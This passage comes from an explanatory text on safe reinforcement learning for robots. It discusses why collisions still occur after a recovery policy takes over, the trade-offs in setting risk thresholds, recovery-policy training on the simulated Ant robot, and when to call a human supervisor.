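The remaining collisions happen after the recovery policy has taken over. If the recovery policy had control for only one or two steps before a collision, the warning probably came too late. The engineer can compare this time with how long successful rescues took. Raising γ_risk or lowering the risk threshold gives an earlier warning but interrupts more harmless actions. Checking actions more often, as in Bresa, needs more computation.

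A faster network helps only if computing time causes the delay. SEVI's critic took a few milliseconds less than an ensemble, but this hardly mattered on the USB task because the robot chose an action every 100 ms.

If the recovery policy had enough time and still failed, it needs better training. *SafeExplorer* reports that 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, over 40 times the rate on a simpler robot. Ant's recovery policy had trained with a strong penalty on large control signals, which limited how hard it could correct. Weakening such a penalty would allow stronger corrections but also rougher movements. Another option is to record more escapes, but this takes an operator's time and perhaps causes a few more collisions.

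Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor when recovery is hard to learn. This works if the robot can safely stop and wait for the person. If it is already sliding towards an obstacle, a warning a few steps before the collision leaves the person no time to react.
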